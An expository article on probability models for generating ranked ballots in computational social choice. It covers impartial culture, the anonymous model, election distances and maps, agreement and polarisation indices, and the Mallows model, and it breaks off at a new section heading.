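# Statistical models for generating ranked ballots: Mallows, urn, square, cube and single-peaked

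## Ranked ballots, simulated elections and the uniform baseline

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Much of it concerns elections in which each voter ranks the candidates. Researchers often study how a voting rule behaves by running it on artificial elections that a computer draws from a probability model, called a statistical culture. In the simplest and most widely used culture, every voter picks a ranking at random, and all rankings are equally likely. In other models, voters share opinions, copy each other or line up along a political spectrum.

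### Rankings, scores and majorities

An election consists of m candidates and n votes. Each vote is a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. There are m! possible rankings, which is 6 for three candidates, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten.

In an election with five voters and three candidates, A, B and C, two voters rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and one ranks C > A > B. A candidate's plurality score is its number of first places, so A and B tie with two each and C has one. With m candidates, the Borda score gives a candidate m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to zero. Here B wins with 6 points, while A has 5 and C has 4.

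A different approach compares the candidates two at a time. A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two, forming a majority cycle. This election therefore has no Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate in these pairwise comparisons. The cycle arises even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because different voters make up the three majorities.

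The swap distance between two rankings (also called the Kendall tau distance) is the number of candidate pairs that they order differently. With m candidates, it ranges from 0 for identical rankings to m(m − 1)/2 for opposite ones. Suppose the fifth voter swaps A and B and votes C > B > A, which is at swap distance 1 from the old ballot. B now beats A by three to two and still beats C, so B is the Condorcet winner.

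These methods can disagree sharply. In *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, Guilbaud (1952) retells an example made up by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. It has sixty voters: 23 rank A > C > B, 19 rank B > C > A, 16 rank C > B > A and 2 rank C > A > B. A has the most first places and C the fewest, but head to head C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19.

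### Why researchers simulate elections

One example is enough to prove that a voting rule can fail, but not to show how often it does. Most experiments measure how often cycles arise, how often two rules pick different winners, or how long an algorithm takes to find the result.

A computer can go through every possible election only when there are very few voters and candidates. Veselova (2012), in *The Difference Between Manipulability Indexes in IC and IANC Models*, counts 4.3 × 10¹⁶ possible elections for just eight voters and five candidates. Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, note that studies of rules for electing committees commonly use 100 candidates and 100 voters. Some of those rules are also NP-hard to compute, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every input, so only trial runs can show how long a typical election takes.

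Researchers also use real ballots, but many sources offer only three or four candidates, as Szufa and colleagues note, although elections with fifteen or more are not rare. Real data that fit a particular question are also hard to find. With a probability model, an experimenter can generate ballots for any number of candidates and voters, and can increase one property, such as agreement among the voters, while holding everything else fixed.

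### Impartial culture

*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues, 2025) defines a statistical culture as a probability distribution over all (m!)ⁿ possible lists of n rankings of m candidates. If voters are independent and follow the same distribution, the probabilities of the individual rankings determine the whole culture. Impartial culture gives each ranking the probability 1/m!, so every list of n ballots is equally likely.

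To sample from the uniform baseline, a program shuffles the candidates once per voter. *Winning in the Limit* (2026), which studies committee elections under this model, uses an equivalent method in which each voter gives each candidate a random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates from highest number to lowest.

The random numbers look like a detour, but they make exact results possible. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*, give the argument. Fix the numbers u₁, …, uₙ that candidate A receives from the n voters. A rival falls below A on ballot i with probability uᵢ, so the chance W(u) that A beats this rival by a majority depends only on A's own numbers. Given those numbers, the contests against different rivals are independent, and A beats all m − 1 of them with probability W(u)^(m−1). Averaging over u gives A's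 chance of being the Condorcet winner. Since there is never more than one such winner, and all candidates are alike, the chance C(m, n) that an election with an odd number of voters has one is

C(m, n) = m ∫ W(u)^(m−1) du.

For three voters, W(u) = u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃ − 2u₁u₂u₃. With three candidates, the integral equals 17/54, so C(3, 3) = 17/18, and one election in eighteen has no Condorcet winner.

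Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, the French mathematician to whom the literature traces impartial culture, reached the same figure in 1952 by counting. He arranged the six rankings of three candidates around a circle so that neighbours differ by one swap: ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC. Three voters can vote in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and a cycle arises only when their rankings occupy every second place on the circle. Two sets of three rankings do this, and each can be assigned to the voters in six ways, which gives 12 cases, or 5.6%. The share rises with the number of voters, to 7.0% for five, 7.8% for nine and 8.4% for twenty-five, and approaches 8.77%.

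Guilbaud gave a formula for the limit but no derivation, only a remark about the usual methods. According to Monjardet, in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, English-language authors cited the paper mainly for this number. Embar and Zeilberger (2022) confirm the limit in *Counting Condorcet*, writing it as 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) = 0.0877…, and their exact count for 19,999 voters already gives 8.774%.

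Guilbaud's number came from tabulating possibilities, and it serves as a baseline rather than a forecast. He cautiously suggested that if cycles turned up much more often than one time in ten over a long run of real votes, it would be reasonable to look for a specific cause.

Under impartial culture, a Condorcet winner becomes much less likely as the number of candidates grows. In simulations with 25 voters, there is no Condorcet winner in about 8% of elections with three candidates, 24% with five and nearly half with ten. In 1974 Jerry Kelly conjectured that adding candidates or voters always makes a Condorcet winner less likely. Kim and Shin proved this for odd numbers of voters in 2026, showing that adding one candidate or two voters strictly lowers the probability, except in the trivial cases of a single voter or two candidates.

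### Equally likely ballots or equally likely tallies

Under impartial culture, elections differ if different voters cast the same ballots, but the result usually depends only on how many voters chose each ranking. The impartial anonymous culture therefore makes every such tally equally likely. Veselova credits it to Kuga and Nagatani (1974) and to Gehrlein and Fishburn (1976). In *The Impartial, Anonymous, and Neutral Culture Model*, Eğecioğlu and Giritligil (2013) also ignored the candidates' names, so that two elections count as the same if relabelling voters and candidates turns one into the other.

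The models already differ with two voters and three candidates. There are 6² = 36 ways to cast the two ballots. If we ignore who cast which ballot, there are 21 tallies. For n voters and m candidates, the number of tallies is the binomial coefficient "n + m! − 1 choose m! − 1", here 7 choose 5. If we also ignore the candidates' names, five structures remain.

| How the two ballots relate | Example | Swap distance | Ballot lists (of 36) | Tallies (of 21) | Impartial culture | Anonymous | Anonymous and neutral |
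|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | ABC, ABC | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1/6 | 2/7 | 1/5 |
| Top two exchanged | ABC, BAC | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| Bottom two exchanged | ABC, ACB | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| One candidate moved from top to bottom or back | ABC, BCA | 2 | 12 | 6 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/5 |
| Opposite | ABC, CBA | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |

The first row shows the main difference. Impartial culture makes a tally with two different rankings twice as likely as a unanimous one, because either voter could have cast either ranking. The anonymous version makes all tallies equally likely, which raises the probability that the two voters agree completely from 1/6 to 2/7.

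Voters in the anonymous model are therefore not independent, because once the first has voted, the second is more likely to vote the same way. With three voters and two candidates, the chance that all three vote for a given candidate is 1/4, compared with 1/8 under impartial culture, according to the documentation of prefsampling, a software package for drawing such votes. The package generates these ballots by drawing rankings from an urn and returning each one with an extra copy. The urn model includes both uniform models as special cases.

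Cycles are rarer under the anonymous model than under impartial culture. With five voters and three candidates, Embar and Zeilberger's counts give 540 cyclic lists of ballots out of 7,776 (6.9%), but only 12 cyclic tallies out of 252 (4.8%). Cycles need ballots spread over several rankings, and more lists of ballots produce a spread-out tally than a concentrated one. A cyclic tally corresponds to 45 lists on average and a tally without a cycle to about 30, so cycles are more likely under impartial culture, which gives every list equal probability.

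For 2k − 1 voters, Embar and Zeilberger prove that exactly 2 × (k + 3 choose 5) of the (2k + 4 choose 5) tallies are cyclic. For large k, the first number is approximately 2k⁵/120 and the second is approximately 32k⁵/120. The chance that three candidates have no Condorcet winner therefore tends to 1/16, or 6.25%, compared with 8.77% under impartial culture.

Whether the distinction matters in practice depends on the size of the election. With ten candidates and a hundred voters, the chance that at least two voters share a ranking under impartial culture is only about 0.14%. Almost every tally then consists of a hundred different rankings, all such tallies are equally likely, and the two models nearly coincide. Veselova examined how much the share of elections in which some voter gains by misreporting a preference could differ between impartial culture and the version without names, for up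 to ten voters and ten candidates. With three or four candidates, the difference can be large enough to change which voting rule looks more vulnerable to misreporting, but it is negligible from six candidates on.

With few candidates and many voters, impartial culture and the anonymous model produce different elections. Under impartial culture, the share of voters who prefer A to B approaches one half as the electorate grows, and with 10,000 voters it is typically within about half a percentage point of that. Under the anonymous model with three candidates, the share typically differs from one half by about 19 points, however many people vote.

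### An unrealistic model that everyone uses

The most obvious flaw of impartial culture as a model of real voting is that a large electorate splits almost evenly on every pair of candidates. The model also assumes that no candidate is better known or better liked than another and that voters' opinions do not cluster.

The 8.77% depends on that exact balance. Embar and Zeilberger calculated that if one of the six rankings has probability 3/8 and the other five have 1/8 each, the chance of a cycle is 1.7% with 59 voters and 0.9% with 79, and it falls to zero as the electorate grows. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The Impartial Culture Maximizes the Probability of Majority Cycles*, proved that for three candidates and very large electorates, impartial culture makes cycles most likely among all cultures that do not have a cycle built into their probabilities, including cultures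 that allow ties within a ballot. They conjectured that the same holds for any number of candidates. A frequency of cycles computed under impartial culture is thus better read as an upper bound than as an estimate.

Researchers know all this and use the model anyway. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*. They downloaded the papers that three large artificial intelligence conferences (AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS) published between 2010 and 2023, plus IJCAI's from 2009. A program kept those that mentioned both elections and experiments on at least two pages, and the team then read the rest. They chose keywords to limit the reading without being very restrictive. Of 846 papers at IJCAI 2023, 41 passed the keyword search and 7 the reading. This left 163 papers across all the conferences with experiments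 on elections of three or more candidates. In 130 of these, voters ranked the candidates. Most of the others dealt only with approval ballots, on which voters just mark the acceptable candidates.

| Model | How it makes votes | Share of the 130 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Every ranking is equally likely | 54.6% |
| Mallows | Votes scatter around one central ranking | 28.5% |
| Euclidean | Voters and candidates are points; nearer candidates rank higher | 20% |
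| Urn | Each drawn ranking returns to the urn with extra copies | 15.3% |
| Single-peaked | Votes fit a left-to-right order of the candidates | 9.2% |
| Single-crossing | Votes can stand in a line along which each pair of candidates changes order at most once | 4.6% |
| Group-separable | Votes come from a tree of candidates by reversing branches | 3% |

The shares overlap because a paper can use several models. All the votes were synthetic in 62.3% of the papers, and 16.2% (about 21 papers) used only impartial culture, a share that Boehmer and colleagues call worrying.

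Boehmer and colleagues still accept impartial culture as a "common yardstick", provided that it is used alongside other models. The model is simple and has no parameters, so every experiment that uses it with a given number of voters and candidates draws from the same distribution. This lets teams compare their results, which they may not be able to do if they chose different settings for a Mallows or urn model.

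They are more critical of experiments where a better model was available. In one group of studies, a few judges, at most fifty, rank a larger number of items to recover a true order of quality. The Mallows model describes this situation directly, since it treats each ballot as a noisy reading of one correct ranking. Researchers in this group rarely used it, and they used impartial culture even more often than researchers elsewhere.

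## How generated elections are measured and compared

Impartial culture and its anonymous version differ in how often they produce cycles, but a single statistic cannot measure how similar two models are overall. To compare whole elections, researchers generate many from each model and calculate the distance between them, which is how much one election would have to change to become another.

### Ignoring the names

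Candidates' names carry no information in a simulated election, because the program may make A the favourite in one run and F in the next. Names can't be used to match real datasets either when, like a city council election and a survey about sushi, they have no candidates or voters in common. A useful distance between elections should therefore ignore the names of candidates and voters, as the anonymous and neutral model does.

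*Map of Elections* (Szufa, 2024) gives an example with two small elections. Three children rank animals: pig > snail > rabbit, snail > pig > rabbit and rabbit > snail > pig. Three adults rank food: risotto > salad > pizza, pizza > salad > risotto and salad > pizza > risotto. Replacing pig with pizza, snail with salad and rabbit with risotto turns the children's ballots into the adults' ballots, in a different order.

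Two elections that match in this way are isomorphic, and a computer can check this quickly. The first ballot of one election must correspond to some ballot of the other, and choosing that ballot determines how every candidate is renamed. With n voters, there are only n renamings to try.

### The isomorphic swap distance

Most pairs of elections do not match exactly, and the isomorphic swap distance measures how far they are from doing so. It applies to elections E and F with the same number of candidates and the same number of voters. Let π be a way of renaming E's candidates as F's candidates, and let σ be a way of pairing E's voters with F's voters. The distance is the smallest total number of swaps over all choices of both:

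d(E, F) = min over π and σ of Σᵢ swap(π(vᵢ), u_σ(i)),

where vᵢ is the i-th ballot of E and u_σ(i) is its partner in F.

Suppose E has the ballots A > B > C, B > C > A and B > A > C, while F has X > Y > Z twice and Y > X > Z once. If A becomes X, B becomes Y and C becomes Z, two ballots match exactly and the third, B > C > A, becomes Y > Z > X, which is two swaps from X > Y > Z. If A becomes Y and B becomes X instead, two ballots still match and B > C > A becomes X > Z > Y, which is only one swap from X > Y > Z. The distance cannot be zero, because F has a repeated ballot and E does not, so it is 1.

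The distance soon becomes impractical to compute as the number of candidates m grows, because there are m! ways to pair the candidates. Once they are paired, pairing the voters is a routine assignment problem. Szufa proves that computing the distance is NP-hard even with four voters. If all ballots in one election are identical, the distance is the total swap distance from the other election's ballots to the single ranking that fits them best, known as a Kemeny ranking, and finding that ranking is already NP-hard for four voters.

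Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Distance Measures Among Elections*, calculated this distance for every pair among 340 elections with 10 candidates and 50 voters. That was the largest size they could finish within a few weeks, even on a powerful computing cluster. Calculating it for elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters is infeasible.

### Frequency matrices and the positionwise distance

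Szufa and colleagues devised the positionwise distance as a fast substitute. It compares elections by their frequency matrices, which summarize the ballots by giving the share of voters who put each candidate in each position. Every row and column in each matrix adds up to 1.

Their worked example has two elections with four candidates and three voters. The ballots of the first are A > B > C > D, A > C > B > D and D > B > C > A. Those of the second are X > Y > Z > W, Y > X > W > Z and W > Z > X > Y. The two matrices, side by side, are:

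| Position | A | B | C | D | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2nd | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4th | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The next step compares single columns by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one column into the other. Moving a share δ of the votes by k positions costs δ × k. To turn A's column into Y's, one third of the votes must move from first place to second, at a cost of 1/3. To turn A's column into Z's, one third must move down one place and another third down two, at a cost of 1. The same numbers come from adding up each column from the top, position by position, and summing the absolute differences between the running totals. The sixteen costs are:

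| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last step pairs the candidates to minimize the sum of the distances between their columns, and this minimum is the positionwise distance. Pairing A with Y, B with X, C with Z and D with W gives 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. No pairing can give less, because every column of the first matrix contains a 2/3 and no entry in the second exceeds 1/3, so at least a third of the votes must move in each column. Pairing A with X and B with Y instead raises the sum to 2.

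In larger elections, two candidates may both be closest to the same candidate in the other election, but a standard assignment algorithm still finds the best overall pairing in polynomial time. The two elections can have different numbers of voters because the matrices contain shares. The earth mover's distance also accounts for first place being closer to second than to last, unlike a cell-by-cell comparison.

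Raw distances grow with the number of candidates. Boehmer and colleagues proved that two elections with m candidates can be at most (m² − 1)/3 apart, and dividing by this maximum gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. For four candidates the maximum is 5, so the two elections in the example have a normalised distance of 4/15, or about 0.27.

### Four reference elections

A distance of 0.27 is easier to interpret with reference points. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) proposes four elections for this purpose. In the identity election, all voters cast the same ballot. In the uniformity election, every candidate takes every position equally often. In the antagonism election, half of the voters rank the candidates in one order and the other half in the reverse order. In the stratification election, all voters agree on which half of the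 candidates is better, but within each half every candidate takes every position equally often.

For four candidates the matrices are as follows, with each cell listing the shares for A, B, C and D in that order.

| Position | Identity | Uniformity | Antagonism | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ½, 0, 0, ½ | ½, ½, 0, 0 |
| 2nd | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0, ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 |
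| 3rd | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0, ½, ½, 0 | 0, 0, ½, ½ |
| 4th | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ½, 0, 0, ½ | 0, 0, ½, ½ |

An election can be defined by its matrix, because any table of whole-number counts whose rows and columns all have the same sum summarizes some set of ballots. With m candidates, producing the table takes at most m² − 2m + 2 different rankings, or 82 for ten candidates.

The distances between the four have exact formulas. To get from identity to antagonism, for example, half of the votes for the candidate in position j must move to position m + 1 − j. This adds |m + 1 − 2j|/2 to the distance, which comes to m²/4 over all candidates.

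| Pair | Positionwise distance (m divisible by 4) | Normalised, for many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, uniformity | (m² − 1)/3 | 1 |
| Antagonism, stratification | 13m²/48 − 1/3 | 13/16 |
| Identity, antagonism | m²/4 | 3/4 |
| Uniformity, stratification | m²/4 | 3/4 |
| Identity, stratification | (m² − 4)/6 | 1/2 |
| Uniformity, antagonism | (m² − 4)/6 | 1/2 |

With twelve candidates, the normalised distances are already within a few percent of the limits in the last column. Mixing two of the matrices in different proportions gives elections along the path between them, and an equal mixture lies exactly halfway.

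Impartial culture has the uniformity matrix on average, but the matrix of a sampled election usually differs from it. In *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) found that elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters drawn from impartial culture were at an average distance of 0.09 from uniformity. A gap of that size between an election and a model may therefore be only sampling noise.

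### Maps of elections

Given the distance between every pair of elections, a program can draw the elections as points on a plane, with similar ones close together. Szufa and colleagues generated 480 elections, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters, from 18 models. They added the four reference elections and 80 points on the paths between them. They placed the points with the Kamada–Kawai algorithm, which treats each pair as if it were joined by a spring whose resting length is the distance between the two elections. The algorithm moves the points to reduce the total tension. Making such a map takes at most a few hours on a desktop computer.

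A flat map cannot reproduce all the distances between elections. For example, ten elections may all be equally far apart, but ten points on a plane cannot be. To measure the distortion, Szufa and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten new datasets for each of four election sizes. The correlation between distances on the map and positionwise distances was about 0.97 at every size, but for individual pairs of elections, the larger of the two distances exceeded the smaller by 21% to 26% on average. For the map with 100 candidates, this average fell to 16% when they left out pairs of elections that were very close together.

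Short distances on a map are the least reliable. In the 2022 work on expected matrices, a map that shows each model as a single point placed one single-peaked model almost eight times too close to its nearest Mallows model. The drawing algorithm also starts at random, so the map varies slightly between runs. A model that supplies half of the elections will seem to fill more of the space than one that supplies a tenth. Closeness on a map is best treated as a hint to check against the actual distances.

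The 0.97 figure covers only the step from positionwise distances to the drawing. The earlier step, from isomorphic swap distances to positionwise distances, is less accurate. Boehmer and colleagues used their 340 elections to test how closely several distances that are quick to compute follow the isomorphic swap distance.

| Distance | What it compares | Correlation with isomorphic swap distance |
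|---|---|---|
| Positionwise | Columns of the frequency matrices, by earth mover's distance | 0.745 |
| Pairwise | For every two candidates, how many voters prefer each | 0.708 |
| Positionwise, cell by cell | The same columns, by plain differences | 0.563 |
| Bordawise | The sorted lists of Borda scores | 0.430 |
| Discrete | How many ballots fail to match exactly | 0.342 |

The positionwise distance came first. The closest alternative, the pairwise distance, is NP-hard to compute. It also gives a distance of zero between the uniformity and antagonism elections, because every pair of candidates ties in both.

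A correlation of 0.745 is good enough to tell broad types of election apart, but comparisons between elections from the same model are less reliable. The correlation was 0.48 among impartial culture elections and 0.24 among elections with voters and candidates on a line, but it was 0.86 among Mallows elections, which range from near-unanimity to near-randomness depending on the dispersion.

### What a frequency matrix leaves out

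Positionwise distance ignores how candidates' positions are combined within each ballot. For example, with six voters and three candidates, one election can contain each of the six rankings once, while another contains A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B twice each. Every candidate takes every position twice in both elections, so both have the uniformity matrix and the positionwise distance between them is zero. But every pair of candidates ties 3 to 3 in the first election, while the second has a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 2.

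Different models can also have the same expected matrix. For example, in votes that are single-peaked on a circle, the candidates are arranged in a ring, and a voter's top t candidates form an unbroken arc for every t. To sample a vote, a program picks a random first choice and keeps adding a neighbour on the left or right of the arc. Since the ring has no ends, every candidate is equally likely to take every position, as under impartial culture. Elections from the two models therefore land together near uniformity on the map.

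Ballots from the ring model are very different from those generated under impartial culture. With ten candidates, a given ring allows only 2,560 of the roughly 3.6 million possible rankings. A voter's second choice is always a neighbour of the first on the ring, while under impartial culture it is a neighbour two times in nine. Because the two models lie close together on the map, an experimenter who picks models by their position could take them for near duplicates.

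In *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections*, Boehmer, Cai and colleagues (2023) study how much elections with the same position matrix can differ. They took 480 generated elections with 8 candidates and 80 voters, and for each one generated 100 pairs of elections with the same matrix. For about half of the matrices, all of them near uniformity, the largest isomorphic swap distance they found within a pair was more than 20% of the maximum possible. These figures are lower bounds, since their sampling method was not designed to find the most distant pairs. Near identity, the matrix constrains the ballots much more.

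The matrix determines every score that depends only on positions, including plurality and Borda scores, but it reveals little about Condorcet winners. Of the 480 elections, 94 had no Condorcet winner, but for 92 of these, another election with the same matrix does have one. On average, 2.6 different candidates could be the Condorcet winner with the same matrix. Boehmer and colleagues also found that no single-peaked election could have produced the matrix of any election in their dataset that was not single-peaked, so the matrix was enough to tell the two kinds apart there.

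The positionwise distance works worst in the region between the uniformity and antagonism elections. It puts these two elections half the maximum distance apart, while their isomorphic swap distance appears to approach the maximum as the number of candidates grows. Few real elections fall in that region.

### Agreement, diversity and polarisation

Researchers compare two elections using a distance and describe a single election using an index. The most common index is agreement. It is calculated by finding, for each pair of candidates, the absolute difference between the share of voters who prefer the first and the share who prefer the second, then averaging over all pairs. Agreement is 1 when all ballots are identical and 0 when every pair ties.

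Uniformity and antagonism both score 0 on agreement. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, note that one earlier paper used one minus agreement to measure diversity and another used it to measure polarisation. They consider it a measure of disagreement only, and propose two new indices to distinguish a society with a full range of opinions from one split into two opposing camps.

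Both indices rest on a generalisation of the Kemeny ranking. Choose k rankings, measure the swap distance from each ballot to the nearest of them, and add up the results. The smallest total that any choice of k rankings can achieve is the k-Kemeny distance, κₖ. With n voters and m candidates, let M = n × m(m − 1)/2, the total if every voter were as far away as possible. Then

polarisation = 2(κ₁ − κ₂)/M,

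diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + … + κₙ/n)/M.

In an antagonism election, one ranking fits the ballots as badly as possible and two rankings fit them perfectly, so κ₁ = M/2, κ₂ = 0 and polarisation is 1. In a diverse election, a second ranking helps less, and some distance remains even with many rankings. The diversity index adds up these remaining distances, giving less weight to larger k.

With six voters and three candidates, M = 18. If each of the six possible rankings appears once, any single ranking is 9 swaps from the ballots in total. Using two opposite rankings reduces the total to 4, and each further ranking reduces it by 1. Polarisation is therefore 2 × (9 − 4)/18 = 0.56, and diversity is (9 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/18 = 0.71.

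| Ballots of the six voters | Agreement | Diversity | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C six times | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A > B > C and C > B > A, three times each | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All six rankings once | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, twice each | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The elections in the last two rows have the same frequency matrix but differ on all three indices. This is possible because the indices use the ballots or the pairwise majorities, which the matrix does not contain.

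When there is no majority cycle, agreement equals 1 − 2κ₁/M, so all three indices come from the same family of distances. The formula fails when there is a cycle, because no ranking can agree with every majority. In the last row, it would give 0.11 instead of the actual 0.33.

These indices also take a long time to compute, because finding κ₁ alone is NP-hard. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore approximate, choosing the k rankings only from ballots that voters cast. They prove that the best choice of this kind at most doubles the true distance. Their experiments used 8 candidates and 96 voters. With so few candidates, they could draw the map using the isomorphic swap distance itself, and the indices correlated with distances from the reference elections on that map.

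The values are hard to compare between elections of different sizes. Uniformity has a polarisation of 0.23 with 8 candidates, because every ranking in it appears with its reverse, but only 0.05 with 100. Its diversity grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of candidates, m, and even the most diverse election with far fewer than m! voters is much less diverse than uniformity.

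## The Mallows model: noise around a central ranking

The Mallows model generates ballots for electorates that fall between complete agreement and random voting. It starts from one central ranking of the candidates, and each voter independently casts a ballot that tends to resemble it. The statistician Colin Mallows proposed the model in 1957, and some researchers call it the normal distribution over rankings, as Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) note in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*.

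### The formula

The model has two parameters, the central ranking σ and the dispersion parameter φ, which lies between 0 and 1. With m candidates, the probability of a ballot r is

P(r) = φ^d(r, σ) / Z, where Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

and d(r, σ) is the swap distance between the ballot and the centre. Each extra pair of candidates on which a ballot contradicts the centre multiplies its probability by φ. The constant Z makes the probabilities of all m! rankings add up to 1. If φ = 0, every voter casts the central ranking. If φ = 1, the model is impartial culture.

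For three candidates with the centre A > B > C and φ = 0.5, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625.

| Ballot | Pairs that contradict the centre | φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | none | 1 | 0.381 |
| A > C > B | B and C | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| B > A > C | A and B | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| B > C > A | A and B, A and C | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C > A > B | A and C, B and C | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C > B > A | all three | 0.125 | 0.048 |

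The average ballot is 0.90 swaps from the central ranking, compared with 1.5 under impartial culture. With more candidates, the same φ produces relatively less disagreement, so many experimenters set a rescaled parameter, norm-φ, instead.

Mallows explained his formula by imagining a judge who compares the candidates two at a time. On each pair, independently of the others, the judge contradicts the central ranking with probability p, which is less than one half. If the verdicts contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again; otherwise they form a ranking, which the judge submits. *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) shows that this process gives the Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p), because each extra mistake replaces a factor of 1 − p with p. For example, φ = 0.5 corresponds to p = 1/3. Condorcet described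 the same kind of voter in 1785, as someone trying to work out which policies are best for society.

### Drawing a vote by repeated insertion

The judge's procedure is a poor way to sample votes. With φ = 0.5, it discards two attempts in nine for three candidates, but for ten candidates it succeeds only about once in 280,000 attempts. Programs use repeated insertion instead, a method that Doignon and colleagues published in 2004. The program takes the candidates in central order, from best to worst, and inserts them one by one into a growing ballot. Candidate number i goes into position j, where 1 is the top and i the bottom, with probability

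φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)).

The bottom position agrees with the central ranking and is the most likely. Each higher position is φ times as likely as the one just below it.

Here is one draw with four candidates, the centre A > B > C > D and φ = 0.5. At each step after the first, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1.

1. A starts the ballot.
2. B goes second with probability 2/3 and first with probability 1/3. The random number is 0.41, which is below 2/3, so the ballot is A > B.
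3. C goes third with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and first with 1/7. The random number is 0.93, which is above 6/7, so C goes first and the ballot is C > A > B.
4. D goes fourth with probability 8/15, third with 4/15, second with 2/15 and first with 1/15. The random number is 0.60, which lies between 8/15 and 12/15, so D goes third and the ballot is C > A > D > B.

The probability of this sequence is 2/3 × 1/7 × 4/15 = 8/315, or about 2.5%. The ballot and the centre order three pairs differently (A and C, B and C, B and D), so the formula gives the same probability, 0.5³/(1.5 × 1.75 × 1.875) = 8/315.

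The same argument works in general. When candidate number i goes into position j, it lands above i − j of the candidates already on the ballot. The centre ranks all of those above it, so the insertion creates i − j disagreements. Later insertions never change the order of the candidates already there, so the disagreements add up to the ballot's swap distance d, and the product of the insertion probabilities is φ^d/Z. Each ranking arises from exactly one sequence of insertions, so this product is its full probability. Since the probabilities at every step add up to 1, the probabilities of all rankings do too, which proves the formula for Z.

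To insert a candidate, the program can start at the bottom and flip a biased coin at each position to decide whether to stop there or move up. This takes fewer than 1/(1 − φ) flips per candidate on average, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of candidates, unless φ is close to 1, when it grows with the square of that number.

### How often the better candidate comes out ahead

A program could equally well insert the candidates from worst to best. The central favourite then goes in last, and putting it in position i creates i − 1 disagreements. It therefore ends up in position i with probability φ^(i−1)/(1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)), and comes first with probability (1 − φ)/(1 − φ^m). With many candidates, this approaches 1 − φ, which is one half for φ = 0.5 and one tenth for φ = 0.9. For three candidates and φ = 0.5, the expected frequency matrix is:

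| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 2nd | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| 3rd | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |

Mallows also found the chance that a ballot ranks one given candidate above another. As Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014) recall in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, it depends only on φ and on how many places apart the two are in the centre. If the gap is k places, the centrally better candidate comes out ahead with probability

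(k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k).

| Places apart in the centre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 66.7% | 76.2% | 83.8% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| φ = 0.9 | 52.6% | 54.4% | 56.1% | 59.6% | 66.1% |

For neighbours, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + φ), and the probability rises with the gap.

### Why majority cycles vanish

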